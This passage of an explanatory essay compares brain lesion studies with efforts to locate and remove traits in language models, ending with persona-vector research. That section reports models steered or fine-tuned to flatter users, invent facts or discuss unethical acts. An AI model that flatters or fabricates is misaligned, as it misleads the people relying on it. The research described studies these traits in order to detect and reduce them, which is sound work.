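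Plaut cut connections at random in two places. Cuts between the spelling units and the next layer mostly harmed abstract words. Cuts to the "clean-up" units, which pull a rough pattern of meaning towards an exact one, mostly harmed concrete words, which have richer meanings and depended more on the clean-up. But as Malharin and colleagues emphasise, random cuts in either pathway sometimes produced the opposite deficit, so both halves of a double dissociation could come from damage to the same pathway.

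Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, in which units for letters connect directly to 113 features of meaning, which also connect to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, each from different random starting weights, and stopped when the networks handled abstract and concrete words about equally well. They then made ten copies of each network and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections, from one set at a time. Damage to the connections between letters and features usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies showed the reverse. Damage to the connections among features harmed concrete words more, with a few borderline exceptions when the damage was light.

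The result for the letter connections is less impressive than it sounds, because a copy could count as having a deficit for concrete words if it did worse on them by any margin. Among 100 randomly damaged copies, some will usually do better on concrete words and some worse. Juola and Plunkett (2000) make the same point in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* about their own single-mechanism network, whose apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. This is a problem for reasoning from individual patients, since the patients who become famous are those with the most extreme patterns.

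The result for the meaning connections is more informative because it shows that lesions can reveal real differences in what parts of a network do. Nobody designed these connections to serve concrete words, but during training they took on a function that concrete words depended on more than other words did. Random damage revealed this in nearly every copy of the network. Repeating the damage many times and examining the whole distribution of results made the finding possible.

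Bullinaria and Chater objected in 1995 to a whole family of such demonstrations. They argued that double dissociations in networks without modules are usually an effect of small size, and disappear in larger networks that spread the work more widely. Bullinaria explains why. An output unit adds up contributions from the units before it,

S = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

and the answer is correct if S is far enough on the right side of zero. Suppose S should be positive and equals 5. If it consists of 100 contributions of 0.05, removing one of them hardly matters. If it consists of one contribution of 20 and another of −15, removing the 20 reverses the answer, and a single unit behaves like a module of its own. In a network with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), Bullinaria found many individual contributions larger than the total, while with 100 hidden units there were very few. He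 estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of units before these effects go away.

In the larger networks, the words learned earliest survived the most damage. Regular words reinforce one another during training, because the same changes to the weights help with both "mint" and "tint". The network learns them early and with some margin for error, and irregular words fail sooner under damage. This is a single dissociation, since Bullinaria and Chater never found regular words failing sooner than irregular ones.

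Bullinaria later found a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. If irregular items appear about 30 times as often as regular ones in training, their frequency makes up for their irregularity. Light damage then mostly impairs regular items, heavy damage mostly impairs irregular ones, and the right amounts of two kinds of damage produce the double dissociation. Frequency and irregularity have to balance quite exactly, but real languages may come close to this balance because irregular words tend to die out unless people use them often.

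Bullinaria thinks the disagreement over Plaut's network is mostly about the word "module". Whether or not the two pathways are called modules, they contributed differently to the two kinds of word. That explains the difference between the pathways but not the opposite deficits within one pathway. The network's small size might explain those deficits, since its hidden layers had only ten units each. The same objection probably applies to the 2024 replication, because each of its words has at most four letters and so activates very few letter units.

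However, size cannot explain every case. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one kind of network to form the past tenses of English verbs. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned to get 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. When they instead left the network intact but hid the regular ending 60% of the time during training, it got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right. Each network used a single system for both kinds of verb, although the scores alone might suggest one system for rules and another for exceptions. Chater has since concluded that double dissociation is not, as a general principle, a reliable way to uncover the mind's structure, and that researchers must weigh each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

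### When the intact parts change

In 1994, the psychologist Martha Farah challenged a different premise, which she called the locality assumption. This is the assumption that when one part of a system is damaged, the remaining parts go on working as before. If a system cannot do A after losing part X, we can conclude that X does A only if this assumption holds. Farah used several models to show that it can fail when the parts interact. Damage to one part changes the input to others, so the remaining behaviour is what the whole altered system does.

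Damage to the parietal lobe can cause neglect, a condition in which patients ignore one side of space. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (Xu, Jha and Nachev, 2018) cites evidence that further damage, to part of the frontal lobe on the other side of the brain, can reverse it. Apparently the first lesion had upset a balance between competing areas, so the deficit reflected what the intact areas were doing as well as what the damaged one had stopped doing. If lesions only subtracted functions, a second lesion would never restore an ability. Language models can also compensate after an ablation, which leads to the opposite error of underestimating what the ablated part contributed.

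Intact parts can also mislead by covering only some of a unit's work. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained small networks to classify logical arguments and then disabled one hidden unit at a time. Without its fifth unit, one network failed on arguments of the form "if … then" and made no errors on the form "not both … and". From its behaviour, anyone would call this an "if … then" unit. But when they examined its activations in the intact network, the unit turned out to respond to both forms. For the second form it was readable without being necessary. Medler and colleagues concluded that behaviour alone would have given them the wrong picture of the network's internal structure. (With only nine hidden units, this network is also the sort Bullinaria warns about.)

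### Why more patients do not help

Modern studies combine brain scans from many patients. A computer divides each scan into small cubes called voxels and tests, for each voxel separately, whether patients with damage there are more likely to have the deficit. This method, called mass-univariate, treats damage at each voxel as independent of damage at the others. That assumption is false for strokes, because areas supplied by the same artery tend to die together when it is blocked.

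In real patients nobody knows the true location of a function, so nobody can measure the resulting error. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, got round this by combining real lesions with invented functions. They took scans of 581 stroke patients and did the following:

1. Choose a voxel, and suppose that some function depends on it alone.
2. Label a patient as having lost the function if the patient's lesion includes that voxel.
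3. Run the standard test at every voxel in the brain.
4. Measure the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the cluster that passes the test.

They repeated this for all 90,469 voxels that at least four lesions had hit. The average error was 15.7 mm, enough to move a function into a different lobe. The errors followed the branching of the arteries, whereas random surrounding damage would have produced errors in no consistent direction. Most prominently, they moved functions from the cortex into the deep white matter (the fibres beneath it). Since people's arteries have much the same layout, a second study would repeat the error, and a larger one would only make the wrong location look more certain.

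When a function depends on one voxel, the cluster always contains that voxel, so the 15.7 mm error comes from treating the cluster's centre as the function's location. But Mah and colleagues also ran more realistic simulations, in which damage to at least 20% of a standard brain area caused a deficit nine times out of ten. The average error in these was 15.9 mm from the cluster's centre and 15.2 mm from its most significant point, so using that point instead would hardly have helped.

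The most significant point can lie entirely outside the critical area. Suppose a function needs the whole of area A, so that damage to either half, A₁ or A₂, causes a deficit. Area B has nothing to do with the function but shares an artery with A. Ten patients have damage to A₁ and B, ten have damage to A₂ and B, and twenty have damage elsewhere. All twenty patients with the deficit have damage to B, but only ten have damage to A₁ and only ten to A₂, so the function appears to sit in B.

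Mah and colleagues simulated a case like this, in which a deficit followed damage to either of two areas, one in the parietal lobe and one in the frontal lobe. Damage to each had been proposed as a cause of neglect. The standard test put the critical location mostly outside both areas, in the superior temporal gyrus of the temporal lobe. An earlier study of real patients had placed neglect in that same gyrus. The study may still be right, but its result is what one would expect if neglect followed damage to either of the other two areas.

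Their remedy is multivariate mapping, which analyses all the locations together. If the example also included five patients with damage to B alone and no deficit, B would still have the strongest association when each area was tested separately. But a model that considered all three areas at once could predict every deficit from A₁ and A₂, without using B. Mah and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole pattern of damage in the neglect simulation, and it gave the most weight to the two correct areas. In patients not used for training, it correctly identified 80% of those with the simulated deficit and 97% of those without it. The method needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and it can't separate areas that are always damaged together. In the example, no analysis could rule out B without the five extra patients.

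In a commentary, the neurologist Hans-Otto Karnath and his colleague David Smith welcomed multivariate methods but disagreed with Mah's group about why and how to use them. Nachev (2014) replied for the group in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*. He argued that the main reason to switch to multivariate methods is the complicated shape of lesions, which matters even when a function has a single location. He also objected to Karnath and Smith's practice of dividing the brain into a few large regions before the analysis, because the misleading correlations remain hidden inside each region. In his view, correcting for lesion size doesn't help either, because lesions that reach the cortex are generally larger than deep ones, so the correction biases the analysis against the cortex.

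Xu and colleagues later separated the two issues more clearly. If a function depends on several scattered areas but the lesions are random, univariate mapping needs more patients and will still find roughly the right places. If the lesions have a structure of their own, it is biased however many patients there are. (Lesion network mapping, which looks for a circuit that scattered lesions have in common, addresses only the scattering.)

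This dispute also affects the evidence on Broca's area. Nachev thinks bias from lesion shape could explain why so many recent studies locate functions in white matter, as the study of 134 stroke patients did. The criticism applies less easily to that study, because Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues analysed nine regions together and also compared patients who had damage in one place but not the other. But they used predefined regions, and damage to the fibres they identified was very strongly correlated (0.915) with damage to a neighbouring tract. The evidence against locating the function in Broca's area is therefore stronger than the evidence for locating it in any particular bundle of fibres.

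A stroke often damages several brain regions supplied by the same artery, so researchers can attribute a lost function to the wrong region. In a language model, a researcher can disable any weight on its own, but overlapping directions can cause a similar error, because a trait may weaken when the researcher has removed only a neighbouring direction.

### A microprocessor with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much the methods of neuroscience, including perfectly precise lesions, could reveal about the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers whose design engineers understand completely. They used a simulation accurate enough to run three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

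Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each stopped one or two games. Some were necessary only for Donkey Kong, and by the usual reasoning these would be Donkey Kong transistors, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation that the other two do not. A fourth game might need it as well. A developer who tests an edited model on three kinds of prompt could likewise mistake a component for the source of a trait because nothing else in the test happened to use it.

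The comparison is imperfect because engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, so a single fault often stops it completely, while large trained networks tend to degrade gradually. Jonas and Kording also think that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation instead of running a whole game. This suggests that lesions may be more useful for locating narrow behaviours than broad dispositions.

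They also note that disabling a larger unit, such as the separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not call that understanding. No search of the processor, however detailed, would find what makes the machine play Donkey Kong instead of Pitfall, because the processor reads the game's instructions from memory and uses the same transistors to carry them out whichever game it is.

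## Has a personality trait or an obsession been located in, or cut out of, a human brain?

Lesion-deficit mapping developed mostly through studies of patients who had lost an ability, such as speaking or reading irregular words. Changes in character are harder to study, because judging whether someone has become ruder or more apathetic requires knowing what they were like before, and very few patients took a personality test before their stroke.

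### Acquired sociopathy

The famous early case is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod passed through the front of his brain in 1848. Modern research owes more to a patient known as EVR, the comptroller of a home-building firm. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) summarises his history. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from beneath his frontal lobes, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the frontal lobes near the midline. He still did well on cognitive tests, but he lost all social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. Eslinger and Damasio, who published the case in 1985, named the change acquired sociopathy.

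EVR had behaved acceptably for most of his life, and his antisocial disposition appeared only after the operation. It therefore can't have been stored in the tissue he lost. At most, that tissue had helped to restrain such behaviour.

Even that role is hard to assign to one area. Damage to the ventromedial area is not required for acquired sociopathy, which researchers have also reported after damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes, the front of the temporal lobes, the thalamus, the basal ganglia (a group of structures deep in the brain) and the brainstem. Some patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes never became antisocial.

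De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched the literature for people who had become antisocial after an injury to the frontal lobes or neighbouring regions. They found 85 usable cases, 48 with damage to both hemispheres and 37 with damage to one. Because they looked only for such people, we cannot tell from these cases how often similar injuries leave character intact.

The same lesion may also affect personality more in some people than in others. In four closely matched patients, Tranel and colleagues found that damage to the right ventromedial area changed a man's personality but not a woman's, while damage to the left changed a woman's but not a man's. The larger collection is consistent with this, since 25 of the 33 men with one-sided damage had it on the right. But it contains only four women with one-sided damage, three on the left and one on the right, which is too few to settle whether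 the sexes differ.

### Personality after a head injury

Head injuries are much more common than tumours like EVR's, and they often change personality. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies and estimated that about 28% of patients meet the criteria for a personality disorder caused by the injury. With a broader definition of personality change the estimate was 68%, but it fell to 42.5% when they corrected for unpublished studies and rose to 73.7% when they left out one unusual study.

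The changes tend to last, but so far they do not map well onto places in the brain. Burns and colleagues judge the evidence for such links to be poor, and their summary of case studies suggests why. All five patients with impulsivity had frontal damage, but so did all five with apathy, which is nearly the opposite. Location within the frontal lobes may still matter. Three of the four patients with unstable emotions had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and a separate study of patients with confined frontal lesions found a similar link. But the numbers are tiny, and the case reports cover only people whose personality changed.

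Head injuries are also poor evidence of where a trait is located, because a violent blow can tear fibres throughout the brain as well as bruise its surface. One study of 28 patients with brain lesions found similar increases in neuroticism and in scores for addiction and criminality wherever the damage was.

A lesion map of a personality trait can only be as accurate as the ratings it is based on, and measuring the trait may be as hard as finding the lesion. In a five-year follow-up of 19 severely injured patients, 69% of patients and 80% of their relatives thought the patient's personality had changed, but the two groups agreed on almost no specific changes other than a decrease in excitability. Standard personality questionnaires often detected little change.

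### Compulsive writing and religion in epilepsy

In the 1970s the American neurologist Norman Geschwind proposed a link between the temporal lobe and a person's whole character. With Stephen Waxman, he described patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who, between seizures, wrote compulsively and at great length, became deeply preoccupied with religion or morality, lost interest in sex, and found it hard to end a conversation. The compulsive writing and religious preoccupation resemble language models' fixations on particular themes.

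Geschwind's case rested partly on a proposed mechanism. When surgeons remove both temporal lobes from a monkey, it becomes placid and sexually indiscriminate, as if things had lost their usual emotional meaning. A seizure focus irritates the same region without destroying it, so repeated discharges might have the opposite effect and attach strong emotion to ordinary events. Everything would then seem significant and worth writing down.

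Two studies provided some quantitative support. Sachdev and Waxman (1981) wrote to patients with epilepsy asking about their health. Those with temporal lobe epilepsy replied more often, and their replies averaged about 1,300 words, compared with about 100 for the others, though a few very long letters could have raised that average considerably. Bear and Fedio (1977) designed a questionnaire covering 18 traits, including religiosity and the urge to write. Patients with temporal lobe epilepsy scored higher than healthy people and people with neuromuscular disorders.

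Neither of those comparison groups had a brain disorder or was especially likely to have a psychiatric one. When Mungas (1982) gave the questionnaire to more suitable groups, it did not distinguish temporal lobe epilepsy from psychiatric illness, and he concluded that it measured psychological disturbance in general. Rodin and Schmaltz (1984) found that, among people with epilepsy, high scores were not specific to those with temporal lobe epilepsy. However, Bear and colleagues reported in 1982 that structured interviews could distinguish hospitalised patients with temporal lobe epilepsy from other psychiatric inpatients.

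Selection bias probably explains part of Geschwind's impression. A patient who sends the doctor a forty-page letter about God is memorable, and is more likely to see a neurologist who studies behaviour. Some patients clearly fit the description, but it is still doubtful whether the traits form a syndrome, and whether the temporal lobe contributes more to them than chronic illness, medication or mood.

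### Lesion network mapping

If lesions in many different places can produce the same trait, perhaps what they share is a network. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and others introduced a method based on this idea in 2015, called lesion network mapping. It uses functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain areas in people lying at rest in a scanner. The procedure is as follows:

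1. Trace each patient's lesion onto a standard brain.
2. In scans of about 1,000 healthy people, correlate activity at the lesion's location with activity at every other voxel, and combine the results into one map for that lesion.
3. Overlay the maps of all the patients and keep the voxels that are connected to most of the lesions, often at least 75%.
4. In many studies, also compare the maps with those of lesions that caused other symptoms.

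The method does not use the patients' own connections. It assumes that the healthy average is a good guide to what each patient's brain was like before the damage.

Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, applied this method to 61 published cases of aggression after brain damage. The lesions were scattered, with 23 in the frontal lobe and 22 in the temporal lobe, and no region was damaged in a majority of cases. A single network fitted them only loosely. Sorting the lesions by connectivity gave two groups. Fourteen lesions were connected to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and 47 to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Both groups' connectivity patterns differed from those of 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. Miller and colleagues suggest that aggression has two routes, one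 related to motivation and the other to loss of inhibition.

If network mapping is sound, a trait with no single location could still have a definite network, and a surgeon could target that network's hub. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* (2026), more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials have relied on the method.

### One matrix behind every map

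In December 2024 the neuroscientist Martijn van den Heuvel noticed that a published brain network for psychosis closely resembled those for addiction and depression. He kept finding the same regions in other papers, including ones on migraine and vertigo. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) explain the resemblance with simple algebra.

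Divide the brain into R regions and put the average connectivity between every pair of them into a matrix C, with R rows and R columns. The map for a lesion in region i is then just row i of C. If a lesion covers several regions, its map is the average of their rows. Write each patient's lesion as a vector m, with zeros for the intact regions and entries that add up to 1 for the damaged ones. Up to a constant, the group map is

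map = m₁C + m₂C + … + mₛC

for S patients. The lesions determine which rows go into the sum, and everything else comes from C, which is the same for every condition. If the lesions are scattered evenly over the brain, the sum approaches the sum of all the rows, which gives each region's total connectivity with the rest of the brain, known as its degree.

Suppose a hub has a connectivity of 0.5 with each of four other regions, which have a connectivity of only 0.1 with one another. One disease damages regions 1 and 2, and another damages regions 3 and 4. The hub scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for both diseases, while no other region scores above 0.2 (leaving out each region's correlation with itself). The hub therefore has the highest score on both maps, although the diseases damage different regions and neither damages the hub.

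The maps converge even with few patients. With ten scattered lesions, the simulated maps already had a correlation of more than 0.44 with the degree map, and with 20 to 25, a typical number for these studies, it exceeded 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues also took lesions from a study of people with a disturbed sense of controlling their own actions and moved them around the brain 1,000 times. The median correlation with the original map was 0.75 when they rotated the lesions across the brain's surface, and 0.84 when they placed them at random. For addiction, a map made from 100 lesions in patients with a mixture of symptoms had a correlation of 0.93 with the original addiction map.

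Some studies weight the lesions by how severe each patient's symptoms are, which allows positive and negative weights and so might seem to avoid the problem. It does so only partly. Any symmetric matrix C is a sum of patterns u₁, u₂ and so on, at right angles to one another, each with a strength λ. If w is the total weight that the lesions and symptom scores give to each region, the map is

wC = λ₁(w·u₁)u₁ + λ₂(w·u₂)u₂ + …

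In brain data, a few patterns are much stronger than the rest, so the map will consist mainly of those patterns unless w is nearly at right angles to them.

The published record fits the algebra fairly well. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found 201 studies covering 101 conditions, and re-analysed 102 networks from 72 of them. Of these networks, 78 significantly resembled the degree map. Parts of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the frontal cortex appeared in up to 74% of them. But the average absolute correlation between two networks was 0.40. Two maps with that correlation share only 16% of their variance, so calling all the published maps nearly identical is an exaggeration.

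One of their arguments also seems too strong. They show that nine basic features of C account for 93% of the variance in the maps for which lesion data were available, and infer that the maps contain no substantive information beyond those features. But nine features can combine in many ways, so a map that correctly identified the visual system could also be a combination of them and still differ from a map of the motor system.

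### Specificity tests and better null models

Askham (2026) reports in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi, a Harvard psychiatrist who uses the method, had a similar worry when he first encountered it in 2018. He doubted that it could distinguish between patients when every network came from the same healthy brains. He says he used strict statistical tests to look for a failure in the method and could not find one. After the critique appeared, he and Fox re-analysed their data with neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the results do depend on the condition.

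Their defence is that careful studies find where the patients' maps overlap and then run a specificity test, which compares those maps with the maps of lesions that caused other symptoms. In the example with two diseases, the hub's score of 1.0 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Two maps can look alike and still differ reliably in the details.

Siddiqi objects that the critics did not run such tests, but their paper discusses them and reports simulating them with about 500,000 artificial lesions. Groups of lesions that overlapped only slightly (0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1) passed both the overlap and specificity tests 64% of the time. This is a real concern, although overlapping lesions do have something in common, so a pass may reflect a shared location rather than a shared network. Van den Heuvel does not think any extra testing can fix a method that draws every map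 from one matrix. Fox concedes that his group never published a clear recipe for the analysis, so readers could easily miss the importance of the specificity tests.

A more direct check is to compare the results with a null model, which gives the results expected if lesion location had nothing to do with the symptom. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, build one by moving each lesion to a random place 10,000 times while preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap. (They credit Zalesky and Cash with a similar proposal.) This gives each voxel its own threshold. Because a hub is connected to many of the random lesions, it must be connected to far more of the real ones than an isolated region must be to count as linked to the symptom.

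By this standard, the map for lesions that impaired vision pointed to the visual cortex, and the map for amnesia included the hippocampus, which is necessary for forming new memories. A map for stuttering also survived. No map survived for migraine, for 100 lesions with mixed symptoms or for 100 artificial lesions, and a sound test should find nothing in at least the last two cases. Cui and colleagues also directly compared patients who are unaware that they are paralysed with patients who are unaware that they are blind. When they removed what the two maps had in common, what remained was mainly the motor system for the first group and the visual system for the second.

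Van den Heuvel and colleagues also tried null models, but 70 of 78 maps failed to reach even a lenient threshold when compared with random artificial lesions. Both results can be right if the method works for some conditions but not for most of those published. Cui and colleagues describe successes in vision, memory, speech and awareness of a disability, none of which is a character trait. For addiction and aggression, it is still unclear how much of the published network comes from the lesions and how much from the matrix.

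### Surgery for obsessions

Surgeons cut into brains to change behaviour long before such maps existed. Early operations such as the frontal lobotomy destroyed large areas and often did serious harm, and they declined once antipsychotic drugs arrived. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023), modern lesions are much smaller, and focused ultrasound can now make them without opening the skull.

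Surgeons still use two operations as a last resort for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking. A capsulotomy cuts fibres between the frontal lobes and deeper structures, including the thalamus. A cingulotomy destroys a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the fibres beneath it. Doctors rate symptoms from 0 to 40 and usually count a drop of at least 35% as a response.

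Brown, Mikell and colleagues (2016) pooled the published results and found full response rates of 41% for cingulotomy and 54% for capsulotomy. Serious or permanent adverse effects followed 5% of cingulotomies and 21% of capsulotomies. These patients had been severely ill for years and other treatments had failed, so a response rate of around half is considerable. But most of the studies had no control group. In a small randomised trial by Lopes and colleagues (2014), three of eight patients responded within a year of radiation capsulotomy, compared with none of eight after a sham operation. This is encouraging, but a difference of three patients could easily be due to chance.

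Rück and colleagues (2008) followed 25 capsulotomy patients in Sweden for an average of about 11 years. The mean score fell from 34 to 18. Twelve patients had responded, and nine were in remission (a score below 16). However, ten of the 25 had significant problems with apathy, disinhibition or planning, and only three were in remission without adverse effects. Six of those ten had received high doses of radiation or more than one operation, so smaller lesions might cause fewer of these problems.

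Three of the 25 patients came close to meeting the strict standard for excision, which requires the trait to be gone for good and other behaviour to be intact, and even they may still have had mild symptoms. Apathy as a side effect also makes the benefit hard to interpret. A person who has less drive to do anything may well spend less time washing their hands, in which case the operation has weakened something much more general than the obsession.

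### Smokers who stopped wanting to smoke

A stroke occasionally ends an addiction. Naqvi and colleagues (2007) studied 69 people who had been smokers when they suffered brain damage, 19 of them with damage to the insula. Thirteen of these 19 quit, as did 19 of the other 50. The two groups of quitters differed in how easily they stopped. Twelve of the 13 with insula damage quit at once and without difficulty, did not relapse, and felt no urge to smoke afterwards, compared with only four of the 19 others.

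Later work supports a role for the insula. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* describes a study of 156 smokers hospitalised with strokes, in which insula damage raised the odds of staying off cigarettes for three months. In rats, switching off the insula reduced the effort they made to get nicotine but did not change their behaviour towards food. The rat result is better evidence of separability than the operations for obsessions provide, at least for separating the appetite for nicotine from the appetite for food.

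Some patients have also lost an addiction after damage outside the insula. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* lists single cases involving the globus pallidus, the posterior cingulate cortex or the dorsal striatum. In *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) combined 67 patients from the Iowa group that Naqvi had studied with 62 from Rochester. Of these 129 smokers, 34 lost their addiction by Naqvi's criteria and 69 went on smoking. The researchers tested every voxel for a link with losing the addiction and found no significant one, and the maps from the two hospitals had a correlation of only 0.05.

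The researchers then used lesion network mapping and found that the lesions that ended addiction tended to be positively connected to the insula and the anterior cingulate, and negatively connected to the middle of the prefrontal cortex. The maps from the two hospitals now had a correlation of 0.58. The researchers found a similar pattern in 186 veterans with head wounds, using a questionnaire measure of alcoholism risk.

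Maps drawn from the same matrix tend to look alike, so these similarities are weaker evidence than they would be elsewhere. To address this, the study compared smokers who lost the addiction with smokers who did not, which removes whatever the two groups had in common, and checked the similarities against shuffled data. But the resulting p-values were 0.03 and 0.04, which is modest support for a proposed treatment target. The study also had no comparison group of smokers hospitalised for something other than brain damage. Some of those smokers presumably lose the desire to smoke too, so the study can't show how many of the 34 would have done so without a lesion.

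### Why relief does not show where a trait was stored

Even if damage to the insula does end addiction in many smokers, that doesn't show that the addiction was in the insula, because other explanations fit equally well. *Interoceptive Basis to Craving* proposes that the insula lets people feel the state of their own bodies, including the tension that a smoker feels at the sight of a lighter. Without the insula, the learned link between lighters and smoking might survive and still produce its bodily response, but the smoker would no longer notice that response and act on it.

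A lesion can also relieve a symptom by correcting an imbalance. In neglect, as described earlier, a second lesion can restore attention lost to the first, but that doesn't mean the neglect was stored at the second site. A similar effect might help explain a puzzle about the insula. *Anterior insula stimulation suppresses appetitive behavior* points out that destroying the insula seems to reduce addiction, yet people who use cocaine, heroin or cannabis tend to have less grey matter there. If the insula simply contained the addiction, we would expect people with less grey matter there to be less addicted.

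The clearest example is severe tremor, which surgeons can stop by destroying a small spot in the thalamus. Deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses through an electrode implanted in the same spot, works about as well. But stimulation removes nothing, and its effect is reversible. It must work by changing the signals that pass through that spot, and the lesion may well work the same way. In the vocabulary of dispositions, stimulation masks the tremor. A lesion can mask it permanently, which looks the same from the outside as removing it.

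Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues warn that the place where damage causes a symptom is not always the best place to treat it. If the damage has destroyed a function, there may be nothing left there to repair, and treatment may have to target intact areas that could compensate.

### How far the comparison with networks carries

Someone removing a habit from a language model has several advantages over a neurologist studying brain damage. They can choose exactly where to damage the model, whereas the location of stroke damage depends on the arteries. They can damage a thousand copies of the same model in different ways, so differences between individuals don't confuse the result. They can measure the habit in the same model beforehand, which almost nobody had done for EVR or the patients with head injuries. Restoring the original weights brings back exactly the original behaviour, which confirms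 that the edit caused the change. The weights also stay fixed after the edit unless someone retrains the model, whereas a brain reorganises itself after an injury.

Even when researchers control exactly what they remove, redundancy can hide what the removed part did. Some people lose large parts of both frontal lobes without becoming antisocial, and most models hardly changed when Tagliabue and colleagues removed their pain direction, but the missing part may still have played a role before in either case. Exact control also doesn't distinguish storage from expression. An edit that stops a model from mentioning goblins might have removed the fixation or only blocked one route to the output, as insula damage may do with craving.

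Researchers can add missing controls more easily when they study a model than when they study a brain, but they have to think of running them. Research on Geschwind's syndrome went wrong because it lacked suitable comparison groups, and lesion network mapping spread for a decade before anyone systematically checked what random lesions would produce. A researcher who finds similar directions for flattery, cheerfulness and whimsy in one model also needs to check whether the method produced the similarity, since all three directions come from the same set of activations and a few strong patterns in it may dominate the results. Repeating the extraction with arbitrary groups of sentences would take an afternoon and show how much of the similarity is related to the traits.

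## Is a trait a single direction in a model's activations?

Removing a trait from a network requires first identifying what to remove. The most popular candidate is a direction in the residual stream, and the standard way to find one for a character trait is to compute a persona vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed this method in 2025, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes their main results.

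### Extracting a persona vector

The researcher supplies the name of a trait and a description, such as "insincere flattery" for sycophancy. The rest is mostly automatic:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposing instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and a set of questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
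3. Another language model acts as a judge and scores the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows Chen's recipe with 20 questions, keeps an answer only if it scores at least 50 out of 100 for the intended behaviour and for coherence.
4. For each remaining answer x, the researcher averages the residual stream at one layer over all the tokens of the answer. Call this average h(x).
5. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups:

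v = (mean h(x) with the trait) − (mean h(x) without the trait)

Both groups answer the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what depends on the topic, but any other difference between the groups remains. Suppose the first coordinate tracks agreement and the second tracks enthusiasm, and the sycophantic answers average (5, 4) while the others average (2, 0). Then v = (3, 4), which points more towards enthusiasm than towards agreement because the sycophantic answers also happened to be more enthusiastic.

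The procedure gives a different vector for each layer, and researchers choose which to use in different ways. *Persona Matters* uses a layer halfway through the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried several layers and found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Any two sets of text give a difference vector between the model's activations on them, so obtaining one is not evidence that the model has a direction for the trait. The evidence has to come from testing whether the vector predicts or changes the model's behaviour.

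### How well persona vectors predict and steer

Anthropic reports tests on two small models, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). One test used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The trait's vector was more active before the model began an answer that showed the trait, so it could serve as a warning.

The vectors also predicted how training data would change a model. The researchers selected real conversations that activated the sycophancy vector especially strongly, and models trained on them became more sycophantic than models trained on random conversations. Some of the examples had looked harmless to an AI judge. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions promoted hallucination.

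For steering, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use the formula

h ← h + cμv/|v|

where μ is the usual length of the residual stream at that layer, so c is the size of the push as a fraction of normal. Anthropic found that steering made models discuss unethical acts, flatter the user or invent facts, depending on the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give some idea of the size of the effect. In OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-weight model that had not yet had its training as an assistant, evil vectors raised the average evil score from below 2 out of 100 by between 4 and 26 points, depending on how they extracted and tested the vector. Individual answers varied widely, so steering probably transformed some of them and left many alone.

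*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering increases hallucination and sycophancy more than prompting does, but that it is much worse at giving a model a whole identity.

Removing a trait can make a model less capable. Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on data that made them evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination (wrong answers to maths problems had all three effects), then subtracted that trait's vector from the activations as the models ran. This reversed much of the change in character but lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One likely reason is that steering subtracts the same vector whether or not the trait is active, which gives many activations unusual values.

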